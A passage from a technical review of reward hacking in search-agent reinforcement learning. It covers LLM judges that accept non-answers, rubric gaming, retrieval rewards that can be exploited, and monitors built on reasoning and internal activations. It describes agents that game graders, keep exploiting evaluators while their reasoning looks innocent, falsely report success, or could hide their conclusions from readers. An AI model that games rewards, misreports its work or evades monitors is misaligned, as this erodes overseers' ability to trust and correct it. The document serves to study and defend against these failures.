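|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 66.2% | 79.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.4% | 70.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.4% | 28.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.0% | 15.7% |
| GPT-o1 | 0.9% | 3.4% |
| Claude 4 | 0.7% | 4.1% |

The larger Qwen model was much easier to fool than the smaller one. The two strongest judges rarely failed on this set, although GPT-o1 accepted "Thought process:" 10.8% of the time on another. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, so current judges may do better. But a search agent can learn to exploit even a 1% failure rate during training.

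Asking the judge to reason first, or taking a majority vote over several verdicts, didn't reliably help. Removing the question from the judge's prompt helped a lot, presumably because the judge could then do little except compare the reply with the reference. Training a judge on 20,000 opening sentences labelled as wrong answers brought the failures close to zero, even on phrases it hadn't seen in training.

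Comparing a judge's verdicts with people's on ordinary answers may not expose this weakness, because those answers rarely consist of a single colon. Before relying on a judge, a developer can test it on deliberately bad answers, such as a blank, the question itself, a copied passage, a list of four candidates, and the correct answer to a different question. The test takes minutes, and search agents or older question-answering systems have produced most of these answers.

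Selvam and Ghosh tested how well models check answers against passages. Three models wrote answers from altered passages, and the same models then judged those answers while seeing only the original passages. They caught the false fact in 84.6% of the answers that followed the altered version, but in only 66.7% of the 45 answers that gave both the true and the false fact. That sample is small, but the result is a concern for search agents, which can learn to hedge by listing several candidates.

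Selvam and Ghosh found no sign that judges are broadly lenient towards answers from their own model. On the same answers, a model caught false facts in its own work 0.5 points less often than the other two models did, with a plausible range from 2.7 points less to 1.7 points more. Judges also flagged some answers that had avoided the planted error. People reviewed 25 of these apparent false alarms and found that none was actually a false alarm. Most of the answers contained some other mistake. An audit that counts only planted errors will therefore make its judge look worse than it is.

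### Is the grader wrong, or the thing it grades?

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) separates grading mistakes from flaws in the grading standard, which can exist even when the grader makes no mistakes. The paper studies models that write long answers to medical and scientific questions. Each question has a rubric, a weighted list of criteria such as mentioning a particular side effect. A grading model decides which criteria the answer meets, and the reward is their share of the total weight.

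The researchers checked for grader failure by giving the same answers and rubrics to three stronger judges from different model families (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6). At each checkpoint, they calculated the share of the training grader's newly credited criteria that all three judges rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. With a stronger grader, GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28% and didn't rise.

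Someone watching only the weaker grader's scores would have had no reason to stop training. But on HealthBench, a separate medical test, the model trained with that grader peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450.

Both graders made the same kinds of mistakes, though the weaker one made about seven times as many. They gave full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, read claims into the answer that it didn't make, or accepted something that was only on the same topic. A judge of search agents could easily make these mistakes too, for instance by accepting an answer that names the river but not the capital when the question asked for both.

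To detect rubric failure, the researchers kept the three strong judges but removed the rubric. The judges preferred the trained medical model's answer on 85.8% of questions with the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answer on 78.4% without it. The trained model had learned from the stronger grader, so better grading had not solved the problem. On a seven-point scale, its answers had gained about 1.1 points for completeness but lost 2.9 for conciseness and 0.9 for factual correctness.

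About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded the presence of something, and less than 9% penalized errors or unwanted content. Evidence coverage has the same bias, since it rewards finding gold passages and doesn't count anything else the agent retrieves. An equivalent audit for a search agent would first ask strong judges whether each answer matches the reference, and then ask them, without showing them the reference, which answer serves the user better. If the judges find that rewarded answers don't match the reference, the developer needs a better matcher. If they confirm the matches but prefer answers that scored lower, the developer needs to reward something else.

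A panel of three strong judges is expensive to run at every checkpoint, so Mahmoud and colleagues also tried a signal that needs no judge. They put the rubric in the model's prompt, sampled answers, and compared how probable the model found those answers with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the model comes to write the same way without the rubric. In all four main runs, it was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked. However, they trained each configuration only once, and nobody seems to have tried the method on search agents. The panel could also miss the same flaws as the graders, since both are language models.

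### Monitoring reasoning and internal activity

Another way to detect gaming is to read the reasoning a model writes before it acts, which works when the model says what it's doing. *BAITBENCH* (2026) gave agents machine-learning tasks with optional shortcuts and examined 681 runs that two judges had classed as reward hacking. In 59% of them, the agent named the shortcut or questioned the method's validity in its own text. A monitor looking for such statements would have missed the other 41%.

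In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) found that an LLM judge was very good at spotting unambiguous cheating on programming tasks, and that adding hidden tests improved detection only slightly. However, a search agent that recalls an answer from memory and adds a plausible citation doesn't leave the obvious evidence that a programming agent leaves when it deletes a failing test.

A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning may also succeed without needing it. In one case study in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026), such a monitor correctly identified which answers a misleading hint had changed, but a rule based only on the final answer did equally well. The monitor may also stop detecting gaming if a developer adds it to the reward. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes agents that were trained under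 strong pressure from a reasoning monitor and kept exploiting the evaluator while their reasoning looked innocent.

Wang, Joshi and colleagues cut off a model's reasoning at various points, force the model to answer, and record the reward, so their test doesn't rely on the reasoning being truthful. A model that is solving the problem usually needs most of its reasoning to get the reward, while one that has found a shortcut can get it almost immediately. In one experiment, they disguised the correct answer to each mathematics problem as the problem's ID number. The method detected cheating with an F1 close to 1.0 (here computed over flagged responses instead of words), while a 72-billion-parameter model reading the reasoning reached about 0.7.

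The test covered mathematics and code, but a similar one should be possible for search agents. The developer would stop the agent before its first search results arrive and force an answer. If that answer earns full reward, the search wasn't necessary. This wouldn't prove that anything was wrong, because some questions are easy, so the developer would have to compare how often it happens in the trained and untrained models.

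Other researchers train a simple classifier on a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while writing. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao, 2026) tested this on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned on examples of reward hacking. The classifier's F1 score, measured against GPT-4o's verdicts on the finished answers, was 0.76 to 0.95 for models trained on a mix of hacking and ordinary examples. However, these models learned to hack by imitation, and reward hacking that emerges from reinforcement learning may look different inside the model.

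*HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied a coding agent that could edit its own tests, and found that detection depended heavily on which cases were labeled as cheating. It measured detection by AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a random bad case above a random good one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. Classifiers trained only on successful cheating had an AUC of 0.13 to 0.65 for attempted cheating, while those trained on all attempts reached 0.96 to 0.998. The same should apply to knowledge injection, so a developer who labels only correct guesses as injection, as the study of DeepRetrieval did, may get a detector that misses incorrect ones.

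*MCAIR* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2026) studies a setting closer to that of search agents. Its classifier looks for tool-using agents that report success after failing to do what the user asked, for example by using a different source from the one requested without saying so. Its F1 score was on average 0.059 higher than that of the best LLM judge. Prompting the agent to review its own work whenever the classifier flagged a problem cut such false reports by 40.6%. The tasks included files that the agent couldn't open or download, which is quite similar to a search that finds nothing.

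Only *Search-G1* tested the idea on agents trained to search. Cheng and colleagues fitted one classifier to predict, before any search, whether the model could answer closed-book. They fitted a second to predict, at the moment of answering, whether deleting the evidence would change the answer. The second had an AUC of 0.96 to 0.97 on Natural Questions and 0.87 to 0.91 on 2WikiMultihopQA. A developer could therefore use it to estimate the result of the deletion test for every rollout without deleting any evidence.

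The classifiers became less accurate as training changed the agent. By step 150, the evidence classifier's AUC on 2WikiMultihopQA had fallen to about 0.6 and the closed-book classifier's to about 0.5, which is no better than guessing. *HACKTRACE* reports that its detector stayed accurate even when its score was used as a penalty in training. The difference may arise because deleting a test is the same act at every stage of training, whereas a search agent's knowledge and its need for evidence change. Cheng and colleagues refitted their classifiers every 25 updates on 300 questions set aside for this, running the closed-book and deletion tests again each time. This kept the evidence classifier's AUC at about 0.88 and the closed-book classifier's at about 0.79, so the classifiers reduce the amount of testing needed but don't replace it.

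## Can retrieval overlap be rewarded without being gamed?

Developers have good reason to want a retrieval reward despite its problems, because an agent trained only on outcomes learns nothing from a question that every rollout gets wrong. This happens often. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Based Credit Assignment for Search-Augmented Language Models*, trained a 3-billion-parameter search agent on 8,192 groups of eight rollouts. In 3,285 of those groups (40%), every rollout failed.

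Outcome rewards also credit searches incorrectly in groups with mixed results. They make a good query less likely if the agent later misread the passage, and a useless query more likely if the agent happened to know the answer. A retrieval reward could correct both mistakes, as long as the agent can't earn it too easily without writing good queries.

### A discouraging first test

*An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents* (Jin, Yoon and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up to *Search-R1*, tested a bonus for retrieving the answer. A correct answer in the right format earned 1. A wrong answer in the right format earned 0.2 for the 3-billion-parameter model and 0.4 for the 7-billion-parameter model, plus 0.1 if a retrieved passage contained the reference answer. The table shows the average exact-match score across seven question sets.

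| Model and algorithm | Without bonus | With bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion, PPO | 0.389 | 0.340 |
| 3 billion, GRPO | 0.382 | 0.385 |
| 7 billion, PPO | 0.434 | 0.419 |
| 7 billion, GRPO | 0.420 | 0.410 |

None of the four differences is a clear improvement, although three are small enough that they might be noise. Larger bonuses made the results worse. Jin and colleagues suggest that the outcome reward already teaches good queries, because finding the evidence leads to correct answers. That's plausible for questions the agent sometimes gets right, but it can't be true of groups in which every rollout fails.

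The design of the bonus may also be to blame. It used the least reliable kind of evidence label. It also went only to wrong answers, which reduced the incentive to answer correctly. Once the 7-billion-parameter model had retrieved the answer string, a correct answer earned 0.5 more reward than a wrong one, compared with 0.6 more without the bonus. Because the bonus was part of a single reward for the whole rollout, training reinforced the wrong answer along with the search.

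### Crediting the search that found the evidence

*Beyond Outcome Rewards* tests whether a different design works better. Huang and colleagues built 14,000 training questions by linking facts from Wikidata, a public database, and recording a Wikipedia passage that supports each fact. One question of this type asks for the dynasty of the father of the monarch who ruled Burma from 1171 to 1174. The agent has to identify the monarch (Naratheinkha), then his father (Narathu), then the father's dynasty. Because the researchers assembled the questions, they knew every subquestion, the passages it required, and which subquestions depended on others.

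They compared three retrieval signals: evidence coverage, a stricter version of it, and answer match (their name for answer containment). The stricter version credits a subquestion only after the agent has also found the evidence for the subquestions it depends on. In one rollout on the Burmese question, the first search found the passages about the monarch and the dynasty but not the one that names the father. That search scored 2/3 on coverage and 1/3 on the stricter version.

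Each signal entered training in two ways. In the whole-rollout version, the reward for rollout $i$ was

$$R_i=F_{1,i}+0.25\,C_i$$

where $F_{1,i}$ is the token F1 of the answer and $C_i$ is the final value of the retrieval signal. GRPO then gave every token in the rollout the same advantage, as usual. In the local version, the reward remained token F1 alone, but the words of each query received an extra advantage. This was half of the search's new progress, measured in standard deviations from the average progress that other rollouts for the same question made at the same search. (Huang and colleagues also adjusted it for the length of the query.)

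The two versions can treat the same search differently. Suppose one of five rollouts answers correctly from memory and retrieves no evidence. The other four answer wrongly, but one of them finds all the evidence in its first search. In the whole-rollout version, the rewards are 1, 0.25, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25, so the rollout that found the evidence gets an advantage of zero. Training neither reinforces its good query nor discourages its wrong answer. In the local version, the wrong answer keeps its outcome advantage of −0.45, while the query gets about +0.89 added to that advantage, for a total of about +0.45. Training then makes the query more likely and the wrong answer less likely, as the developer wants.

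The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with each design. Outcome-only training gave an average token F1 of 51.25 over seven question sets.

| Retrieval signal | Whole rollout | Local |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence coverage | 52.64 | 54.34 |
| Coverage with dependencies | 52.82 | 52.96 |
| Answer match | 52.66 | 53.51 |

Every design beat outcome-only training, and local credit for plain coverage did best. It also raised exact match from 39.2% to 42.6%, so the improvement wasn't just in partial credit. F1 rose 4.8 points on questions that need several facts and only 1.2 points on simpler ones. The paper gives one result per design, and the researchers used the same question sets while developing the method, so the smaller differences in the table may not be reliable.

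A control experiment by Huang and colleagues supports the idea that credit has to go to the right search. They shuffled the local credit among rollouts for the same question, which left the total unchanged but often rewarded the wrong query. Answer match fell to 50.39, below outcome-only training. When coverage credit was shuffled, answer match was still 52.22, perhaps because some credit went to its original query by chance or to another good one.

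Another experiment weakens the original argument for retrieval rewards, which was that they help mainly in groups where every answer scores the same. If that were true, giving local credit only in those groups should preserve most of the gain, but it gave only 52.07 for coverage. Leaving those groups out gave 54.02, almost as good as crediting all groups. Restricting credit also reduces its total amount, so the comparison is imperfect. Still, retrieval credit seems to help mostly by correcting the outcome reward's mistakes in groups with mixed scores.

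### Better at finding, not clearly better at using

Huang and colleagues then tested the outcome-only model and the model trained with local coverage credit on 1,200 annotated questions held out from training. Mean coverage was 27.5% for the outcome-only model and 32.0% for the coverage-trained model. With coverage credit, the number of questions with no evidence fell from 616 to 551, and the number with complete evidence rose from 142 to 167.

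The extra coverage doesn't seem to come from retrieving more text. Searches per question rose only from 2.45 to 2.55, about 4%, while coverage rose by about 16%. The agent also couldn't pad its results much, because each search returned three 100-word passages and a rollout could have at most four turns. That limit is itself a safeguard, since the same reward could produce a very different policy if a developer allowed hundreds of searches.

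At equal coverage, the trained model did not consistently give better answers than the outcome-only model. This is what one would expect from a reward that credits only the words of queries, but it doesn't rule out a change in how well the model reads, because the groups being compared contain different questions. The agent got better at finding evidence, and its answers improved because it had evidence more often. Neither coverage nor token F1 measures whether it based those answers on the evidence.

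One pair of rollouts shows that coverage can still rise when a search adds nothing needed for the answer. The question was where a certain American historian has been a professor since 1966. The outcome-only model found him, Robert Rosenstone of Caltech, on its third search and answered correctly. The coverage-trained model found the same passage on its first search, then searched again and retrieved a second annotated passage about his career at Caltech. This raised coverage from 1/2 to 1, although the first passage already contained the answer. A user might appreciate the confirmation, but the reward would have been the same if the second passage had added nothing.

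### Paying once and capping the bonus

The simplest way to game a retrieval reward would be to find one good passage and keep retrieving it. Huang and colleagues prevent this by paying only for progress beyond the previous best. If $\phi(t)$ is the coverage after search $t$, the search earns

$$e_t=\max\Big(0,\ \phi(t)-\max_{u<t}\phi(u)\Big)$$

On the Slovak question, an agent earns 1/2 for finding the passage about the capital and 1/2 for finding the passage about the Danube. Finding either passage again earns nothing, so the total can't exceed 1, however many searches the agent makes.

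Other systems have similar rules. *EG-GRPO* (2026) starts with a list of facts needed to answer each question and uses a language model to find the first retrieved text that supports each one. Only the search that returned that text gets credit for the fact. *STAMP* (2026) also credits the first search that returns a document, but only if the document supports something that the rollout later verifies. It also limits the total credit for any one step.

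Rewarding each piece of evidence only once can be slightly unfair to fast searchers in the local version. A rollout that finds all the evidence in its first search has nothing left to find in its second. If other rollouts are still finding evidence in their second search, its second query scores below the average and gets negative credit, even if the agent was sensibly checking a doubtful fact.

Rewarding overlap only once also doesn't stop the agent from preferring evidence to correct answers. In the whole-rollout version, the cap of 0.25 limits this problem, because a rollout whose answer has an F1 of 1 always scores higher than one whose answer has an F1 of 0, whatever the two retrieved. But token F1 gives partial credit, so a correct answer with a low F1 can score below a wrong answer whose rollout retrieved more of the evidence. If the reference answer is "Danube", the answer "As far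 as I know, it is probably the Danube" has nine words after normalisation, one of which matches, so its F1 is only 0.2.

| Rollout | Answer F1 | Coverage | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Danube", all the evidence | 1 | 1 | 1.25 |
| "Danube", no evidence | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| "Vltava", all the evidence | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| "As far as I know, it is probably the Danube", no evidence | 0.2 | 0 | 0.20 |

A rollout that retrieves all the evidence but answers wrongly can score higher than one that retrieves none and gives a correct but wordy answer. In general, the rollout with the worse answer scores higher whenever its lead in coverage is more than four times its deficit in F1. An exact-match outcome reward would prevent this, because every correct answer would then earn at least 1 and every wrong one at most 0.25.

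Huang and colleagues measured how often such reversals happen by applying the formula to saved rollouts. Among 2,617 pairs from the same group with different F1 scores, a weight of 0.25 reversed 0.57% for coverage with dependencies and 1.49% for answer match. These low rates are reassuring about the start of training. But the policies that produced the rollouts had never trained on the combined reward, so the rates don't measure how often reversals would occur after an agent had learned to exploit it.

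The cap also doesn't work when all the answers score the same. Then only the bonus varies, and GRPO's normalisation removes its scale, so a weight of 0.001 has as much effect as one of 0.25. If all five answers are wrong and only one rollout found any evidence, that rollout's wrong answer gets an advantage of +1.79 in the whole-rollout version. Lowering the bonus's weight is therefore a much weaker defence than it looks, and local credit is safer here because it doesn't change the answer's advantage.

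### Rewarding selection as well as discovery

Another response is to change what the reward counts. *Harness-1* trains a 20-billion-parameter agent to search and then pass up to 30 selected documents to another model, which answers the question. Such an agent could score well on coverage by retrieving as much as possible and leaving the other model to find the useful parts, so the reward treats finding documents and selecting them separately.

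Let $r$ be the share of relevant documents that the agent encountered at any point, $a_f$ the share of answer documents it encountered, and $a_k$ the share of answer documents it kept in its final selection. The main part of the reward is

$$0.7F_2+0.3r+0.8a_k+0.4a_f+\mathbf{1}[a_k>0]-0.35\max(0,a_f-a_k)$$

where $F_2$ combines the precision and recall of the final selection, with recall weighted more heavily. The agent can gain up to 0.15 for using a variety of tools and lose up to 0.02 for taking many turns. If it selects nothing, its reward is simply −0.2.

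The last term in the formula penalizes finding answer documents and then dropping them. With one answer document, an agent that finds it and keeps it earns 0.8 + 0.4 + 1 = 2.2 from the terms for answer documents. An agent that finds it and drops it earns 0.4 − 0.35 = 0.05, barely more than one that never found it. Finding the document still earns a little, which helps early in training, but the agent gets most of the reward only by keeping it.

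Averaged over eight question sets, the agent encountered 81% of the relevant documents and kept 73%. Context-1, another search agent of the same size, encountered 76% and kept 60%, so it dropped about twice as many relevant documents after finding them. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward, because *Harness-1* also gives the agent software that tracks documents, removes duplicates and records which claims it has checked. The researchers estimate that this software adds about 4 points of recall when the language model stays the same.

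Without the bonus for tool variety, the agent began to rely on a tool that runs several searches at once. It encountered more relevant documents but spent less effort selecting and checking them, and the recall of its final selection levelled off at about 0.53, compared with about 0.60 with the bonus. So although a large part of the reward depended on selection, the agent still drifted towards search without the bonus, probably because searching more was the easier way to raise its score.

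This fix is also easy to game. An agent earns 0.025 for each additional kind of tool it uses, up to six kinds, whether or not it had any reason to use them. It could check one obvious claim just to collect the bonus.

The reward also encourages the agent to keep doubtful documents. Suppose the agent selects all three relevant documents and nothing else, so $F_2$ is 1. If it fills the other 27 places with irrelevant documents, recall stays at 1 while precision falls to 0.1, and $F_2$ drops to 0.36. This lowers the reward by 0.45, whereas dropping the only answer document lowers it by at least 2.15. An unsure agent should therefore usually include documents it doubts. That leaves the answering model to filter out unhelpful passages, which may be fine if it reads well. The reward also requires labels for both relevant documents and answer documents, and unlabelled evidence counts as irrelevant.

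### Paying for documents that make the answer more likely

Wang and colleagues avoid passage labels altogether. Their method, Evidence-based Credit Assignment, measures how much the retrieved documents help a language model predict the reference answer. A frozen copy of the current policy receives the question and the documents $D$ found so far, and the method calculates the average log-probability per token of the reference answer $y^*$, which has $L$ tokens:

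$$\Phi(D)=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\log \pi\big(y^*_\ell \mid \text{question},D,y^*_{<\ell}\big)$$

The agent may search three times. In the version that worked best, search $k$ earns

$$U_k=\frac{\Phi(D_3)-\Phi(D_{k-1})}{6}$$

which counts everything gained from that search onwards. Suppose that on the Slovak question, the first search finds that Bratislava is the capital but leaves the probability of "Danube" at 10%, and the second search raises it to 90%. If "Danube" is a single token, both searches earn $(\ln 0.9-\ln 0.1)/6\approx 0.37$. The first search gets credit because it may have made the second one possible.

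The frozen model's input excludes the agent's reasoning and queries. Some earlier methods included them, which let an agent raise its score by mentioning likely answers in its reasoning without retrieving anything. The method also prevents a search that returns only documents the agent has already retrieved from receiving positive credit for what later searches find.

Another safeguard limits how much GRPO magnifies tiny differences. Wang and colleagues split the eight rollouts into two groups of four and compare each rollout with the mean and standard deviation of the other group, treating any standard deviation below 0.25 as 0.25. If one rollout gains 0.01 and the rest gain nothing, its normalised score is 0.01/0.25 = 0.04. Normalising over all eight rollouts would give it 2.47, however small the gain. The method multiplies the normalised score by 0.1, keeps the result between −0.2 and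 0.2, and adds it to the outcome advantage only for the tokens in which the agent reasons about a search and writes the query. With ordinary normalisation over all eight rollouts, a closely related version of the method scored 36.0% on exact match, compared with 38.1% with the split.

The best version raised average exact match over seven question sets from 37.2% to 38.2% for a 3-billion-parameter model and from 37.8% to 42.6% for a 7-billion-parameter one. The second gain is large partly because outcome-only GRPO did poorly at that size, where two other training algorithms reached 40.6% and 41.1% without this reward.

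In one example, the agents had to find the location of the country with the code ISO 3166-2:CV. The outcome-only agent made the same search three times and answered with the country's name, "Cabo Verde". The agent trained with the new reward found the name, searched for the country's location and answered "central Atlantic Ocean". Across all questions, the share of rollouts with a repeated query fell from 42.4% to 24.8% for the smaller model but rose from 0.7% to 8.4% for the larger one. The rule against rewarding repeated documents therefore doesn't reliably prevent repetition.

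The method gave a usable signal in 97.8% of the groups where every answer was wrong, but having a signal doesn't necessarily help training. When the researchers credited only the query and not the reasoning before it, the signal was present in 98.0% of such groups, yet exact match fell to 35.3%, below outcome-only training. Huang and colleagues, however, got their best results by crediting only queries. The two experiments used different models, signals and weights, and it isn't clear which difference matters.

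An agent can still game the likelihood score through the documents it retrieves. For example, the irrelevant Budapest passage would probably make "Danube" more likely as an answer. Leaving the query out of the scoring prompt doesn't stop knowledge injection, because an injected answer still affects which documents the search returns. The method also recognises repeats by document ID, so a near-copy of a passage counts as new. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this gap. They also acknowledge that an intermediate passage may be essential without making the final answer more likely.

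Unlike coverage, the score gives the agent little reward for searching when the model already gives the right answer a high probability without any documents, because retrieval can't raise that probability much. This is useful, but a user who wants a source might still want that search.

### Paying for evidence the agent needed and used

The reward in *Search-G1* takes the agent's knowledge into account explicitly. Cheng and colleagues calculate it from the outputs of their two classifiers: $b$, the estimated probability that the model could answer without searching, and $d$, the estimated probability that deleting the evidence would change its answer. The reward is

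| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
| Output in an invalid format | −0.1 |
| Wrong answer | 0.05 |
| Correct answer without searching | $1+0.5b$ |
| Correct answer after one search | $1+0.6d(1-b)$ |
| Correct answer after several searches | $0.98+0.6d(1-b)$ |

If the answer fully depends on the evidence, so that $d=1$, a correct answer after one search earns more than a correct direct answer when $0.6(1-b)>0.5b$, so the agent should search when its chance of knowing the answer is below about 55%. If it searches but answers from memory, $d$ is close to 0 and the search earns nothing extra.

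Unlike a coverage bonus, this reward never lets a wrong answer beat a correct one, because a correct answer earns at least 0.98. But it no longer serves the original purpose of rewarding retrieval, because when every rollout fails, the agent learns nothing from one of them having found better evidence. Rewards in such a group differ only between valid and invalid formats, and a format penalty made copying worse in Nagori's experiments.

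On Natural Questions, the 3-billion-parameter model reached 45.3% exact match with 2.1 searches per question, compared with 35.2% and 3.3 searches for the researchers' version of Search-R1. The 7-billion-parameter model reached 51.2% with 1.9 searches, compared with 41.7% and 3.1. These are averages over four training runs. The accuracy advantage over the strongest other method was under 2 points at both sizes and could be due to chance. There is better evidence that the agent searches less and depends more on what it finds.

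The figures below show the effect of removing parts of the reward for the smaller model on 2WikiMultihopQA. The evidence score is higher when replacing a fact in the passages changes the model's searched answers, and when it leaves correct direct answers unchanged.

| Reward | Exact match | Evidence score | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 0.368 | 0.972 | 2.8 |
| No credit for relying on evidence | 0.354 | 0.797 | 2.0 |
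| No penalty for repeated searches | 0.338 | 0.920 | 3.6 |
| Classifiers never updated | 0.357 | 0.906 | 3.2 |

When the reward gave no credit for relying on evidence, accuracy fell only slightly, but the evidence score fell a lot. A developer who tracked only exact match would have missed most of the damage. The penalty for repeated searches is only 0.02, but removing it led to more searches and less accurate answers. A penalty this small can matter because GRPO magnifies it when rollouts would otherwise have equal rewards.

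The same magnification limits the check on whether retrieval was needed. If all the rollouts in a group are correct and made similar numbers of searches, the factor $1-b$ is the same for all of them, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels it. The agent is then trained just as strongly to rely on evidence for a question it knows well as for one it doesn't know at all. The factor matters only in mixed groups, for example when some rollouts search and others answer directly.

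Proof-of-Use and *Search-G1* both reward a measurement of dependence on evidence, so an agent could also learn to look more dependent on evidence than it is. Because the deletion test keeps the agent's reasoning, an agent that states the answer in its reasoning may get little credit even if it read the passages carefully. An agent that holds back its conclusions until the final answer would do better, although its reasoning would be harder for a person to follow. There is no sign that this has happened.
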